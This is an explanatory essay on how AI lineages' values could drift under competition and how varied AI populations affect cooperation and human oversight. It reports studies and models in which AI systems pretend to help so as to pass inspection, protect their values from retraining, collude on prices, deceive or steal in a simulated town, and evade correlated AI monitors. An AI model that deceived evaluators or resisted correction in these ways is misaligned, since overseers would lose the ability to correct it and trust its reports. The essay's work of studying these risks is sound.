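| Counts every lesson equally | 1,000 | 1,000 | 37 |
| Gives recent lessons more weight | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Gives recent lessons more weight | Unlimited | 7 | 5 |

Giving an agent ten times as many lessons delays its first violation only about threefold, and running more copies makes the first violation happen sooner. An evaluator watching 100 copies of an agent that has had 1,000 lessons would probably see a violation within four rounds, compared with 37 for a single copy. An agent that gives recent lessons more weight can never learn a rule permanently, so it has to keep returning to people for lessons.

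Brennan and colleagues also trained small neural networks, first with about 139 lessons in each of 144 situations, then with about 21 rounds per situation that rewarded only the task. One network learned to predict which choice the environment would reward and kept training on its whole history. Its final rate of breaking rules that people had always enforced was 12%. A similar network that trained only on its newest experience broke these rules more than 97% of the time after fewer than four rounds.

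A third network, which also practised on its whole history, learned to repeat whatever had earned it rewards. It never broke its rules in familiar situations, even after the new training. But when the researchers raised the value of the task far beyond anything it had encountered, it broke them 69% of the time. Over centuries, AI systems would probably face many decisions with higher stakes than any in their training. Brennan and colleagues do not claim that large language models would behave like these small networks.

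A permanent prohibition would avoid gradual erosion, but it could also preserve a mistake. Suppose people want a ban on sharing medical records to be broken in 5% of cases, such as when a patient is unconscious. A lineage that can never break the rule will die out the first time the environment rewards breaking it. In one simulation, a deployment of 100 copies that learned from experience had a 92% chance of surviving 139 such situations. The chance was 0.1% for copies with a very strong initial bias towards the rule. The simulation's all-or-nothing penalty is harsher than the penalty in most real markets, where a system that refuses a task usually loses only some of its customers.

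### Faster evolution towards the wrong goal

AI systems that direct their own evolution could adapt much faster than systems under natural selection alone. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* models a population after a change in its environment. The population now does best when 60% of copies take a certain action, up from 40%, but only one copy in 10,000 belongs to a lineage that already behaves in the new way. Natural selection alone takes about 145 generations to remove 99% of the resulting loss of growth. This falls to 22 generations if the other copies can learn and pass on what they learn, and to about six if they also design and test one variant of themselves each generation.

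This speed is useful only if the test is right. If it selects for 55% instead of 60%, nearly all the copies will approach 55% within a few generations, and testing more variants will only get them there sooner. Natural selection can still correct the error because the few copies with the right behaviour multiply faster, but by the paper's formula their advantage is only about 0.5% per generation. Starting from one in 10,000, they would need roughly 1,800 generations to become half of the population, or 900 years at two generations a year.

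The correction can also happen only if the better lineage survives until then, so keeping some older systems in use could be valuable even if they scored worse on current tests.

### Helping people as insurance

Selection could also favour values that benefit people, according to *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*. In its model, an AI system can spend some of its resources on helping people or use them all to copy itself. Helping is a disadvantage in normal times. But now and then a shock, such as a power failure or a flaw in shared weights, hits a whole lineage at once, and people are more likely to restore the systems that helped them. Helping then works like insurance. If people give no other rewards, the share of helpful behaviour that selection favours is:

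p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)(h/H)/r

In this formula, p is the chance of a shock in each generation, and c is the share of resources that helping uses. People restore a helpful system with probability s and a selfish one with probability 1 − s, and r is the difference between these probabilities. The last term compares h, the lineage's ability to restore itself, with H, people's ability to restore it. A negative result means selection favours no help at all.

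With a 2% chance of a shock and a 5% cost, perfect judgement by people supports a 40% share of helpful behaviour if AI systems cannot restore themselves. The share falls to 28% at 90% accuracy and to zero below about 78%. Even with perfect judgement, it is zero if the lineage can restore itself more than about 41% as well as people can. Butler suggested that machines would treat people kindly because their existence depended on people. He was therefore only partly right, because dependence protects people only if they can tell which systems have helped them and keep making the effort to do so. Everyone benefits from that effort, so each person has a reason to leave it to others.

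People could instead restrict the copying of selfish systems, but harsher penalties are not always better. In one example, evaluators misjudge 10% of systems, helping reduces a system's growth by 10%, and pretending to help reduces it by 15%. If the penalty is a 10% cut in copying, selfish systems do best. At 30%, helpful systems do best. At 90%, pretenders do best, because they always pass inspection, while evaluators mistakenly fail some helpful systems.

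Values that people have imposed in this way may not outlast their control. If fully helpful systems leave 5% fewer successors per generation than fully selfish ones, and people stop favouring helpful systems, the ratio of helpful to selfish systems falls by about 92% in 50 AI generations, or 25 years at two generations a year. Values erode more slowly if people continue to favour helpful systems. In three simulations where they did, the average helpful share was still at least 87% after 50 generations, but it was falling towards long-run levels of between 20% and 48%. It typically took 600 to 2,200 generations to get close to those levels, so a population could look well behaved for centuries while its values slowly changed.

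These figures come from invented parameters, and the model treats all AI activity as either helpful or harmful to people. The figures are useful mainly for showing which conditions matter.

### AI systems that consider their successors

In these models, values usually change without any system trying to change or protect them, but real AI systems may try to do either. *Training agents on the aftermath of their actions* mentions evidence that AI models sometimes adjust their behaviour based on how it would affect later versions, and that some describe these versions as their future selves.

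The same post distinguishes knowing an action's consequences from acting on that knowledge. A model may write about its successors without behaving any differently, so researchers would need to check whether such reasoning changes what the model does and what later versions learn.

If models used this foresight to protect their values from training, the failure rate in the retention arithmetic would fall. If a lineage protected its honesty in 19 out of 20 cases where training would otherwise have removed it, it would have an 82% chance of staying honest for 200 years, the same as with good human inspectors. But a lineage that protected a harmful goal equally well would be just as likely to keep it, and would also resist attempts to correct it. People can correct mistakes more easily in systems that do not try to protect their values from human correction.

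### Whether competition will go on acting on values

The AI researcher Richard Ngo has asked whether competition will continue to select for values at all. At present, a system's goals affect its behavior, which affects how many successors it has. A sufficiently capable system might compete in the same way whatever its ultimate goal. Whether it wanted to write poetry or make paperclips, it could first gather resources, defend itself and copy its rivals' best strategies. Selection would then depend on how well systems competed, and not on their ultimate goals. This would block the process that Hendrycks fears, in which systems that care about anything besides survival and spread lose out.

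An AI lineage could keep up with its rivals by postponing action on its values, but only if its goals can wait. If a lineage that valued poetry spent 1% of its resources on poems in every generation and its rival spent nothing, it would be about 2% as large as the rival after 400 generations. It could keep up if it saved the poems for later, but it would have to keep valuing poetry through 400 redesigns without acting on it, and its developers would have little evidence of whether the value was still there.

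Many of the values that people most want AI systems to have, such as honesty and kindness, require action now. A system cannot postpone telling a customer the truth or helping a patient for 200 years. Competition is therefore likely to keep influencing whether systems are honest and kind, even if it stops influencing their more distant goals. Whether it favours or removes honesty and kindness will depend on whether customers, governments and other AI systems reward them.

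### Whether human values would change as much without AI

The economist Robin Hanson argues that human values would drift just as far without AI. Most people in 1726 held views on slavery, religion and the role of women that few of their descendants share, and they might have been horrified by the modern world. If people in 2326 will differ from us as much even without AI, then the possibility that AI systems may not keep today's values is a weaker reason to fear them.

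In two hundred years, an AI lineage redesigned twice a year would go through 400 redesigns, while humans would go through about eight generations. If each redesign had a 1% chance of removing a value, that value would have about a 2% chance of surviving all 400. For a human value to have the same chance of surviving, each generation would need about a 40% chance of losing it. Some opinions change that fast, but affection for children and anger at cheats seem to have lasted for thousands of years. People inherit much of their emotional make-up through genes that change very slowly, and AI lineages have no similar source of stability unless someone gives them one.

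The philosopher Joe Carlsmith replied to Hanson in a series of essays. In *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024), he finds parts of Hanson's criticism of the fear of AI implausible, but agrees that there is a real discomfort in wanting to control the values of the future. People who want to stop AI values from drifting have to explain why they would not also keep their own great-grandchildren's values from changing.

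One possible answer is that how values change matters, as well as how much. Many people stopped supporting slavery after hearing arguments against it and learning what it was like. Similarly, people who value honesty might welcome a successor that had thought harder about what honesty requires. They would have no reason to welcome one that had become dishonest because short answers were cheaper, which is how accuracy declined in the simulated market. Human values can also change for bad reasons, including war and propaganda, so this answer would justify resisting some of those changes too.

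## Why differences among AI systems can make cooperation harder

AI systems that kept good values for centuries could still fail to work together. Suppose several systems are considering a joint project, such as a shared warning network against cyberattacks. If all join, each gets a payoff of 4. If any system stays out, the project fails and those who joined get 0. A system that protects itself instead always gets 3. No system in this example is hostile, and all would do best if all joined.

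A system that joins has an expected payoff of 4 × P, where P is the chance that all the others join too. Joining is worthwhile only if P is above 75%. Suppose each of the others joins 95% of the time, independently. With five others, the chance that they all join is 0.95⁵, or 77%, which is just enough. With six, the chance is 74%, so a careful system stays out. With twenty, each would have to join at least 98.6% of the time.

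If the others share one disposition, for example because they are copies of one model, they all join or all stay out, so the chance that all of them join stays at 95% however many there are. The varied group fails even though each member is just as willing to join. One weakness of the copies is that 5% of the time none of them joins.

A project is much more likely to go ahead if it can do without one participant. If the group with six others needed only five of them, the chance of getting enough would rise from 74% to 97%.

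Game theorists call this kind of problem a stag hunt, because hunters need everyone's help to catch a stag but can each catch a hare alone. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025) tested one with four AI agents. Each agent's payoff was 10 for a successful stag hunt, 0 for a failed one and 3 for a hare, so hunting the stag was worthwhile above a 30% chance of success. Four different models cooperated 0% of the time, while groups made up of two pairs, each from one model family, cooperated 52.2% of the time. When every agent could broadcast a single word before choosing, cooperation rose to 96.7% among the four different models and 100% among the pairs, although the announcements were not binding.

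Madmoun and Lahlou did not test four copies of one model, and the models they used are now old. Still, the result suggests that variety does the most harm when agents cannot communicate, and that a remedy that takes very little effort can be enough when they all share the same goal.

### Shared goals and conflicting goals

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways groups of AI systems can fail. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents with the same goal, and conflict is the same failure among agents with different goals. Collusion is cooperation that people do not want. For example, when German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms, profit margins rose by 28% in areas with only two competitors, probably because the algorithms had learned not to undercut each other.

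Differences among AI systems can cause both miscoordination and conflict. To demonstrate miscoordination, Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules and another on Indian ones. The first learned to pull over to the right for an ambulance and the second to the left. The two then shared a road in 40 simulations and failed to clear a path in 31 of them. Models without this training failed in only two. Each convention works if everyone follows it, and both models had the same goal of letting the ambulance through.

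AI systems can come into conflict even when they all want to be fair. Suppose two systems build a database together and one does 70% of the work. That system believes rewards should match effort and asks for 70% of the income. The other believes partners should share equally and asks for 50%. Their demands add up to 120%, and if neither gives way, they may abandon a project that would have benefited both.

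Talking resolves conflict less reliably. In another of Madmoun and Lahlou's games, four agents could put tokens into a common pot, which the game multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally, so a contributor got back only 0.4 of each token it gave. Agents could also pay to punish one another. Letting them announce their intentions raised contributions from 48% to 71% but lowered average earnings from 184 tokens to 128, because agents that promised to cooperate became targets for exploitation and punishment. When the multiplier was 4, contributors got back every token they gave, and announcements raised contributions from 55% to 100% and earnings from 458 to 480.

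Hammond and colleagues also list seven factors that make failures more likely: private information, network effects, selection pressures, unstable feedback between systems that adapt to one another, a lack of commitment and trust, security weaknesses, and goals or abilities that emerge in a group but that no single member has. They expect miscoordination to become rarer as AI systems get better at communicating and reasoning about others, but they do not expect the same of conflict, because greater ability also helps a system pursue its own interests.

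### Different protocols and meanings

A hundred kinds of AI system form 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs. If each pair needed its own translator, and 1% of translators had a serious unnoticed fault, the systems in about 50 pairs would misunderstand each other. With a shared standard, 100 translators would be enough, one for each kind, but a flaw in the standard could affect all 100 kinds at once.

Developers have already begun to build standards. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol in 2024 to connect models with tools and data, and Google introduced Agent2Agent in 2025 to let agents exchange tasks. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) argues that this approach is limited because nobody can write a protocol in advance for every situation or force agents with different owners to use one.

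Agents can use the same format and still interpret it differently. Davidson and colleagues gave pairs of agents two copies of the same maze, each with about half the squares hidden, and asked them to agree on a route. In one conversation, an agent described squares by row and then column, while its partner put the column first. The mistake was not immediately obvious because the start, (1,1), and the goal, (5,5), look the same in either order.

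Both of these agents were copies of Grok 3, so being alike did not prevent the misunderstanding. Most of the 32 models in the study did worse when paired with a copy of themselves than when solving the maze alone with the same information. The better teams tended to settle their terms early. OpenAI's o3 began by defining a coordinate system, stating where it was, and asking for the information it lacked. The weaker GPT-4.1 mini explained only what the symbols meant.

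In mixed pairs, the result depended heavily on which model spoke first. When a strong model wrote the opening messages and then handed over to a weaker one, the weaker model did much better than if it had opened the conversation itself. Lineages that had been apart for a century could use the same method on a larger scale. They could start with test problems whose answers both knew, then repeat the tests regularly in case their meanings had drifted.

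### Predicting and trusting unfamiliar systems

Similar AI systems may also be better at predicting each other. Take again the deal that pays two honest agents 3 points each, two cheats 1 each, and a cheat 5 if its partner is honest, and suppose that the victim gets nothing. An agent expects its partner to make the same choice as itself with probability q. Its expected points are:

Honesty: 3q

Cheating: q + 5(1 − q)

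Honesty is better if q is above 5/7, or about 71%. Two copies of one model could easily make the same choice more often than that, but two unrelated systems whose choices matched only half the time would fall below the threshold.

Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, because one agent's choice does not cause the other's, and cheating earns more whatever the partner does. Hammond and colleagues mention the argument because many AI agents will deal with near-copies of themselves, which people rarely do. If AI systems reason this way, they will lose one reason to cooperate as their lineages become less alike.

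Trust is also harder if each system has qualities that others cannot check. Suppose half of all AI contractors do reliable work, worth 10 to a customer, and the other half do work worth 2. A customer who cannot tell them apart will pay at most 6 on average. If reliable work costs 7 to produce, the reliable contractors leave the market, even though customers would have paid 8 or 9 for work they knew was reliable. The economist George Akerlof made this argument about used cars in 1970. The problem matters less in a uniform population, because a customer who has tested one copy knows a lot about the others.

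Customers could protect themselves with trial tasks, independent inspections or records of past work. But Bariach and Law (2026) point out in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* that these institutions hardly exist yet for AI agents. They imagine 100 fishing boats that receive a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, and the ten that carry on catch all the fish. More boats might ignore the next warning, even if most captains care about whales. People have norms, reputations and laws to discourage this, and Bariach and Law want developers to work as seriously on equivalents for AI agents as on the agents themselves.

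A deposit could deter even cheats that return under new names. If cheating would gain an agent 2 points and had an 80% chance of being detected, the threat of losing a deposit of more than 2.5 points would make cheating unprofitable. This would work even if the agent never expected to trade again, as long as someone trustworthy held the deposit and judged disputes.

### Unequal power and different time horizons

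In the joint project, every system had the same safe option. But a powerful system may do almost as well alone as it would in the project. If its safe option is worth 3.9 instead of 3, it should join only if it is at least 97.5% sure that the others will too. A weak system whose safe option is worth 2 needs to be only 50% sure. The system that needs the project least is therefore the hardest to recruit, and the project fails for everyone if even one system refuses.

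The weaker systems could offer the powerful one a larger share. If it stood to gain 5 from the project, it would need to be only 78% sure. But it might gain more by threatening the others than by negotiating fairly. Hammond and colleagues warn that differences in model size and training data could also make it easier for one AI system to deceive another. Equal access to advice, or a rule that lets weak systems bargain as a group, might help.

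Systems can also disagree about how much the future matters. Suppose a project costs each partner 5 today and pays each 10 in twenty years. A system that discounts the future by 1% a year values that payment at 8.2 and accepts, while one that discounts it by 10% a year values it at 1.5 and refuses. An AI archivist built to last for centuries might use the lower rate, and a trading agent due for replacement next year might use the higher one.

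The patient system could pay most of the initial cost in return for most of the later income. Developers could also make agents more patient. Hammond and colleagues cite research in which simulated agents that cared more about future rewards cooperated better. However, patience alone would not make an agent care about what happens after it is replaced. The agent would also need to value its successors' interests or have an owner who would outlast it.

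### Experiments with mixed groups

Comparisons of mixed and single-model teams are still rare. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*, Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues (2026) put teams of three agents into a survival game where they explored, made tools and fought monsters. Some tasks required two or three agents to act at exactly the same moment, or one to finish what another had started. The researchers compared the score of each of six mixed teams with the average score its three models achieved when each played with copies of itself.

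All six mixed teams did worse on the tasks that required coordination, by an average of 3.3 percentage points. This is a large drop, since even the best model scored only 17.5% when teamed with copies of itself. On other tasks, five of the six did better, and the average gain across all six was 1.1 points. Coordination scores also depended on which model played which role. A team with one Gemini model and two Gemma models scored 5.0% when Gemini was the warrior and 8.6% when it was the miner, compared with 11.9% for the single-model average. As Tessera and colleagues acknowledge, six teams in one game are only initial evidence.

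AI systems may cooperate less well because they can see which model family each belongs to, rather than because the models themselves differ. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026) tested groups of 9 to 25 agents from several model families. The agents had to elect a leader with at least 75% of the vote or, in another game, agree on whom to remove. No agent had any reason to prefer its own family, but when the agents could see each other's families, they split into factions along family lines. Their success rate fell from 96% to 81%, and they used 55% more tokens.

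When the researchers gave the agents false family names, the agents formed factions based on those names. They did the same with colour labels. When the agents saw no labels, the factions disappeared, although the groups were just as mixed. People also favour members of their own group when the grouping is arbitrary, and the models may have learned this from human writing.

Del Giudice and colleagues recommend hiding the labels from the agents while a coordinating program records which model each one uses. This could conflict with the need for reputations, since agents want to know whom they are dealing with. A compromise would be to show an agent's track record but not its model family. After centuries of divergence, however, lineages might differ so much that no one could hide which one an agent belonged to.

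The study did not include single-model groups, so it cannot show whether the unlabelled mixed groups did worse than uniform ones would have. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026) compared mixed and single-model groups in a guessing task with feedback, and found that mixing models made the agents' behaviour more varied but did not improve the group's performance.

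Groups of agents running the same model can also cooperate poorly, so they are not a high standard for mixed groups to beat. *More Capable, Less Cooperative* (2026) tested groups of ten identical agents on work where they lost nothing by collaborating. Groups of o3 agents achieved only 17% of the best possible result, compared with 50% for the less capable o3-mini. Making all agents the same, or simply making them more capable, would therefore not solve the problem.

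### Five virtual societies

The longest experiment of this kind, *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), lasted 15 days and placed ten agents in each of five virtual towns. The agents could talk, trade, vote on laws and keep diaries, and they had to earn energy to stay alive. The rules banned theft, violence and arson, but the agents had the tools to commit all three. Four towns each used a different model, and the fifth mixed all four.

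| Town | Survivors out of 10 | Rule-breaking in own town | Rule-breaking in mixed town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0% of actions | 0.04% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Mixed | 3 | – | – |

The mixed town's three survivors should be compared with how the same models did on their own. The town had three Gemini agents, two Claude, three Grok and two GPT-5-mini. If each agent had fared as its model did on its own, five would have survived. A difference of two deaths in one town could easily be chance, so it is only weak evidence against variety.

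The mixed town voted more than any other but found it harder to agree. Its economy was the most active and the most unequal. Two Gemini agents committed 216 of its 237 recorded thefts, assaults and acts of arson, so most of the disorder came from a few agents rather than from conflict between different kinds of agents. Grok agents broke the rules about a tenth as often there as they did in a town of their own, which suggests that better-behaved neighbours may have restrained them.

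*Emergence World*, a web post by Emergence AI, the company that ran the experiment, emphasizes the opposite effect, warning that peaceful Claude agents turned to intimidation and theft in the mixed town. This seems minor in the paper's figures, where the two Claude agents committed three violations in 8,168 actions. The post also reports 352 crimes in that town, well above the number in the paper's breakdown.

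The all-Claude town also had problems. Its agents approved 98% of what they voted on, with little sign of real debate. They committed no violent crimes, but the researchers confirmed 18 cases in which an agent begged for credits while pretending to have none, more than in any other town.

Akkil and colleagues ran each setup several times and saw the same broad pattern, but they report detailed figures for only one run of each and make no causal claims. They also used cheaper models instead of each company's best. The experiment supports the claim that an agent's behaviour depends on its neighbours more strongly than it supports the claim that mixed societies do worse.

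### Whether scattered populations must fight

The philosopher Émile Torres, writing as Phil Torres, argued in 2018 that populations that spread into space and grew apart could not avoid the risk of catastrophic war. The argument builds on Thomas Hobbes, who thought that people without a government fight over resources, out of fear, and to gain a reputation for strength, and that a common ruler, which he called a Leviathan, can stop this. Torres was writing about descendants of humans, but much of the argument would apply equally to AI lineages.

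*Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018) gives Torres's three reasons for doubting that space could have a Leviathan, a central authority able to enforce peace. Isolated colonies would evolve into different species with unfamiliar emotions and ways of thinking. Distance would make a common government or even regular communication very difficult. Weapons might be so powerful that the threat of retaliation could not keep the peace. Torres concluded that people should delay space colonisation as long as possible.

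The astronomer Milan Ćirković replied in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* that Torres had projected human aggression onto beings that might not have it. Aggression, territoriality and favouritism towards relatives come from natural selection, which Ćirković expects advanced civilisations to leave behind. They might still have incompatible goals, but he puts the burden of proof on those who think this would lead to war.

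Ćirković also thinks Torres treats very different distances alike. Within the solar system, messages take minutes or hours, which should not make government much harder. Between nearby stars they take years or decades, but ancient empires also coped with slow messages. Only much longer delays might have the effects Torres fears. A weapon that could destroy the Milky Way by scattering its stars would need as much energy as more than 3,000 suns would release if they were converted entirely into energy.

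Ćirković's reply works less well for AI systems, because selection could favour aggression again if competition continues to decide which lineages spread, as Hendrycks expects. Ćirković himself relies on competition when he argues that an AI obsessed with spaceships would spread at the expense of one obsessed with paperclips. Such competition makes some strange goals less likely to survive, but a universe full of systems that won by expanding would not necessarily be peaceful.

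*Thomas Hobbes in Space* makes the simpler objection that isolated colonies with their own resources would have little to fight over. Over the next few centuries, though, most AI systems will probably stay on or near Earth, where they will share electricity, computer chips and land. They would have more to fight over than distant colonies, but it would also be much easier to give them common rules. Torres's argument shows at most that a risk of war would remain, and countries have often stayed at peace without a world government.

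### Markets, coalitions and cheap agreements

One way to give AI systems common rules is to design the markets where they trade. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), a team led from Google DeepMind, distinguish markets that people design from those that emerge unplanned, and sealed markets from those closely connected to the human economy. They think that, by default, the market will be unplanned and have few barriers, so a crash among AI agents could quickly spread to the human economy.

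One proposal is to auction scarce resources, with each person's agent starting on an equal budget, and to issue digital credentials that let agents prove who they are and what they have done. Agents could also earn rewards for contributing to a shared mission, such as developing a treatment for a disease. Such rules would help systems that have little else in common, since buyers and sellers need to agree only on a price and on what counts as delivery. But equal budgets would not make agents equally skilled at bargaining, and someone would still have to stop agents from trading outside the market.

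Hendrycks proposes a coalition of cooperative AI systems that would act together against aggressors. Variety could make such a coalition stronger, because it would not need every member. Suppose any eleven of twenty systems could stop an attacker, and each had a 60% chance of joining. If they decided independently, at least eleven would join about 76% of the time. If all twenty shared one disposition, they would all make the same choice, so the chance would be 60%. If each system's chance of joining were 95%, the varied coalition would be almost certain to succeed, while the uniform one would fail one time in twenty.

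This result is the opposite of the one for the joint project, which needed every system to take part. It holds only if most systems are willing to help. If each system joined only 40% of the time, the varied coalition would succeed about 13% of the time and the uniform one 40%. The members would also have to agree on who the aggressor was, and a coalition strong enough to stop any attacker could itself threaten people.

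The computer engineer Wei Dai doubts that AI systems will find cooperation as difficult as people do. People put a great deal of effort into contracts, supervision and office politics because colleagues have private aims. A company run by copies of one AI system with the same values could avoid much of this, so it might grow far larger than a human company without becoming unmanageable. Systems with different values might also reach agreements easily, perhaps by merging their goals. If Dai is right, many of the difficulties in today's experiments are temporary.

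Easy cooperation among AI systems would not necessarily be good for people. Robin Hanson has suggested that the laws AI systems use to keep the peace among themselves could also protect people. Dai replied that systems able to coordinate in other ways might not need such laws, and people would lose that protection. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, rival European powers agreed on rules for claiming African territory with no African representatives present. Their agreement neither protected Africans from conquest nor stopped many of the same powers from going to war with one another in 1914.

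## What a varied population of AI systems does to human oversight

Even AI systems that cooperate well need human oversight, meaning that people can find out what the systems are doing and correct or stop them. Variety helps because different monitors can catch each other's mistakes, but it also gives people more kinds of system to understand.

Suppose that three AI monitors check payments. Each misses 10% of fraudulent payments and wrongly objects to 5% of honest ones. If the monitors are identical, the second and third add nothing. If their mistakes are independent, the result depends on how many have to object before a payment stops:

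| Objections needed | Fraud missed, identical monitors | Fraud missed, independent monitors | False alarms, identical monitors | False alarms, independent monitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | 0.1% | 5% | 14.3% |
| Two | 10% | 2.8% | 5% | 0.7% |
| Three | 10% | 27.1% | 5% | 0.01% |

With a million honest payments a day, acting on any single objection would produce about 143,000 false alarms, probably more than people could investigate. Requiring two objections would cut this to about 7,000 and still catch 97% of the fraud.

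Real monitors share some blind spots but not all. If three monitors each missed 10% of frauds, including the same 2% that none of them could detect, and their other misses were independent, together they would miss about 2.05%. Adding a hundred more monitors with the same blind spot could not bring this below 2%.

### How models judge and train their relatives

Developers already use AI models to grade and train other models, because models produce more output than people can check. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) examines how similarity between models affects both uses.

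They first needed a fair measure of similarity. Two unrelated models that are each 90% accurate will both be right on 81% of questions, which makes them look alike merely because they are good. The team's measure, CAPA, subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each get 80% of questions right, and every question has one right option and four wrong ones. If the models are unrelated, they both choose the right option 64% of the time and the same wrong option 1% of the time, so their expected agreement is 65%. If they actually agree 79% of the time, κ is (0.79 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or 0.4. A κ of 0 means that they agree no more than unrelated models would.

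CAPA also accounts for confidence. A model that gives an option a 51% chance and one that gives it 49% may choose different answers even though their probabilities are nearly the same. CAPA therefore defines observed agreement as the chance that two models would match if each picked its answer at random according to its own probabilities.

Goel and colleagues had nine models mark 39 models' written answers to 8,707 exam questions without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between marks and similarity. Some of this correlation arose because accurate models deserve higher marks and also tend to resemble accurate judges. After the researchers allowed for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, a large Qwen2.5 model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen2.5 model's answers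 as correct and only 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored 51% on the multiple-choice version and the smaller Qwen2.5 model 41%.

A judge without an answer key will probably accept a mistake it would have made itself. Banning models from grading their own work is therefore not enough, because a model from another company may make the same mistakes.

The training experiment was about "weak-to-strong generalisation", in which a more capable model learns from a less capable one's answers. Researchers study this partly because people may one day have to train systems that know more than they do. Goel and colleagues used 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. The larger models began with an average accuracy of 75.1%. Their smaller supervisors, which had already been trained on each task, averaged 79.2%. After learning from the supervisors' answers, the larger models outperformed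 them, averaging 82.5%.

Students improved most when they had been least similar to their supervisors. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after the researchers controlled for the difference in accuracy. Students seem to have gained knowledge they lacked. On questions the supervisor got right but the larger model got wrong even after training on the correct answers, the student was right 42% of the time. Some of those correct answers may have been guesses.

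Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. The more accurate the models were, the more alike their mistakes were. Differences in question difficulty explained little of this trend, which was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. This is bad for oversight because people will depend most on AI monitors when they can no longer find a model's mistakes themselves.

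All of these results are correlations. To show that similarity causes the bias, researchers would have to make a model less like others without making it worse, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably. The similarity scores also came from multiple-choice tests, and two models that make the same mistakes on those tests could still detect different problems when monitoring an agent.

### Nine judges that count as two

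AI judges from different companies can make correlated errors, which limits how much a panel of them reduces the bias of any one judge. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. By the formula for effective sample size, the nine models provided about as much evidence as 2.2 independent judges.

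The nine-judge panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. Kohli estimates that a panel with the same individual error rates but independent errors would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When the judges were unanimous, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

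Adding more judges of the same kind would hardly help, because a panel with this correlation can't be worth more than about 2.6 independent judges, whatever its size. Better ways of counting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) explains that averaging can suppress the errors of individual judges but not an error they all make.

Human annotators scored 5.8 on Kohli's measure of independence. The comparison favors them because the answer counted as correct was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. On some questions, the models may have agreed on a reasonable interpretation that most people did not share.

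Adding less capable judges can work better than adding more of the best ones. In a test by Hossain and colleagues, six leading models were together worth only 1.9 independent judges. Adding five weaker open-weight models raised this to 3.8 and increased the majority's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. But a panel of only GPT, Claude and Grok did better, at 93.3%. On a second test, about safe answers, where the leading models had a much smaller advantage, the mixed panel was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 68.0% for those three.

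People could be useful monitors for the same reason, even after AI systems become more accurate than they are, as long as people keep making different mistakes from the AI systems. But *The Oracle's Fingerprint* warns that human forecasters could lose this independence as they come to rely on AI tools. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of examples with trusted answers to find the errors that judges share. For this to work over centuries, somebody would have to keep producing those answers without copying them from the judges.

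### Every new kind needs its own inspection

A set of medical questions can test an AI doctor but will not show whether a heating controller leaves the boiler on. Tools for looking inside models are also hard to reuse. One common method trains a second network to sort a model's internal activity into recognisable features, and researchers usually have to repeat the training for each new model. If capable systems converge on the same internal representation of the world, some of this work might carry over, but the similarity measured so far is weaker in the fine detail that an inspector would need.

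Another method is to read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. This works only if the model reasons in words that people can follow and those words reflect what it is doing. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that some oversight techniques depend on features of current models that may not last, and that messages between agents could become unreadable to people.

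Variety also leaves fewer tests for each kind of system. A regulator that can run three million tests can check one kind of system for failures as rare as one in a million uses. With a thousand kinds, each gets 3,000 tests, and passing them all rules out only failure rates above about one in a thousand. A varied population is therefore likely to have more undetected faults, but each should do less damage, because a fault in one of a thousand equally popular kinds affects only a thousandth of users.

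Expertise is even harder to spread across many kinds of AI system than tests are. If an agency with 60 inspectors wanted three specialists on each kind, so that they could check one another's work, it could cover 20 kinds. An inspector who knew a little about 50 kinds might be unable to find a serious fault in any of them.

### Ashby's law of requisite variety

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby stated a general version of this problem in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). He summed up his law of requisite variety as "only variety can destroy variety".

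Imagine a dial with six positions, numbered from zero to five. Something knocks it to one of them, and a controller tries to bring it back to zero. A controller that can turn the dial back by anything from zero to five steps always succeeds. One that can only leave the dial alone or turn it back by one step cannot limit it to fewer than three final positions. In general:

number of possible outcomes ≥ number of disturbances / number of responses

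If AI systems could fail in 100 ways and inspectors had 20 remedies, there would be at least five possible outcomes, and at most one could be the outcome people wanted.

However, the law applies only if the same response to two different disturbances always leads to two different outcomes. A reset button that returned the dial to zero from any position would need no variety. Some controls on AI are a little like that button. Cutting off the power or capping an agent's spending works in much the same way on an AI doctor, an AI trader or a system that nobody understands.

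The usefulness of a shutdown control depends on what happens once the system is off. Switching off a trading agent may cost its owner a day's profit, while switching off the system that runs a hospital could kill patients. A rule that every essential AI system must have a simple backup, which staff regularly practised using, would make shutdown safer. It would also let people stop a system before they had worked out what was wrong with it.

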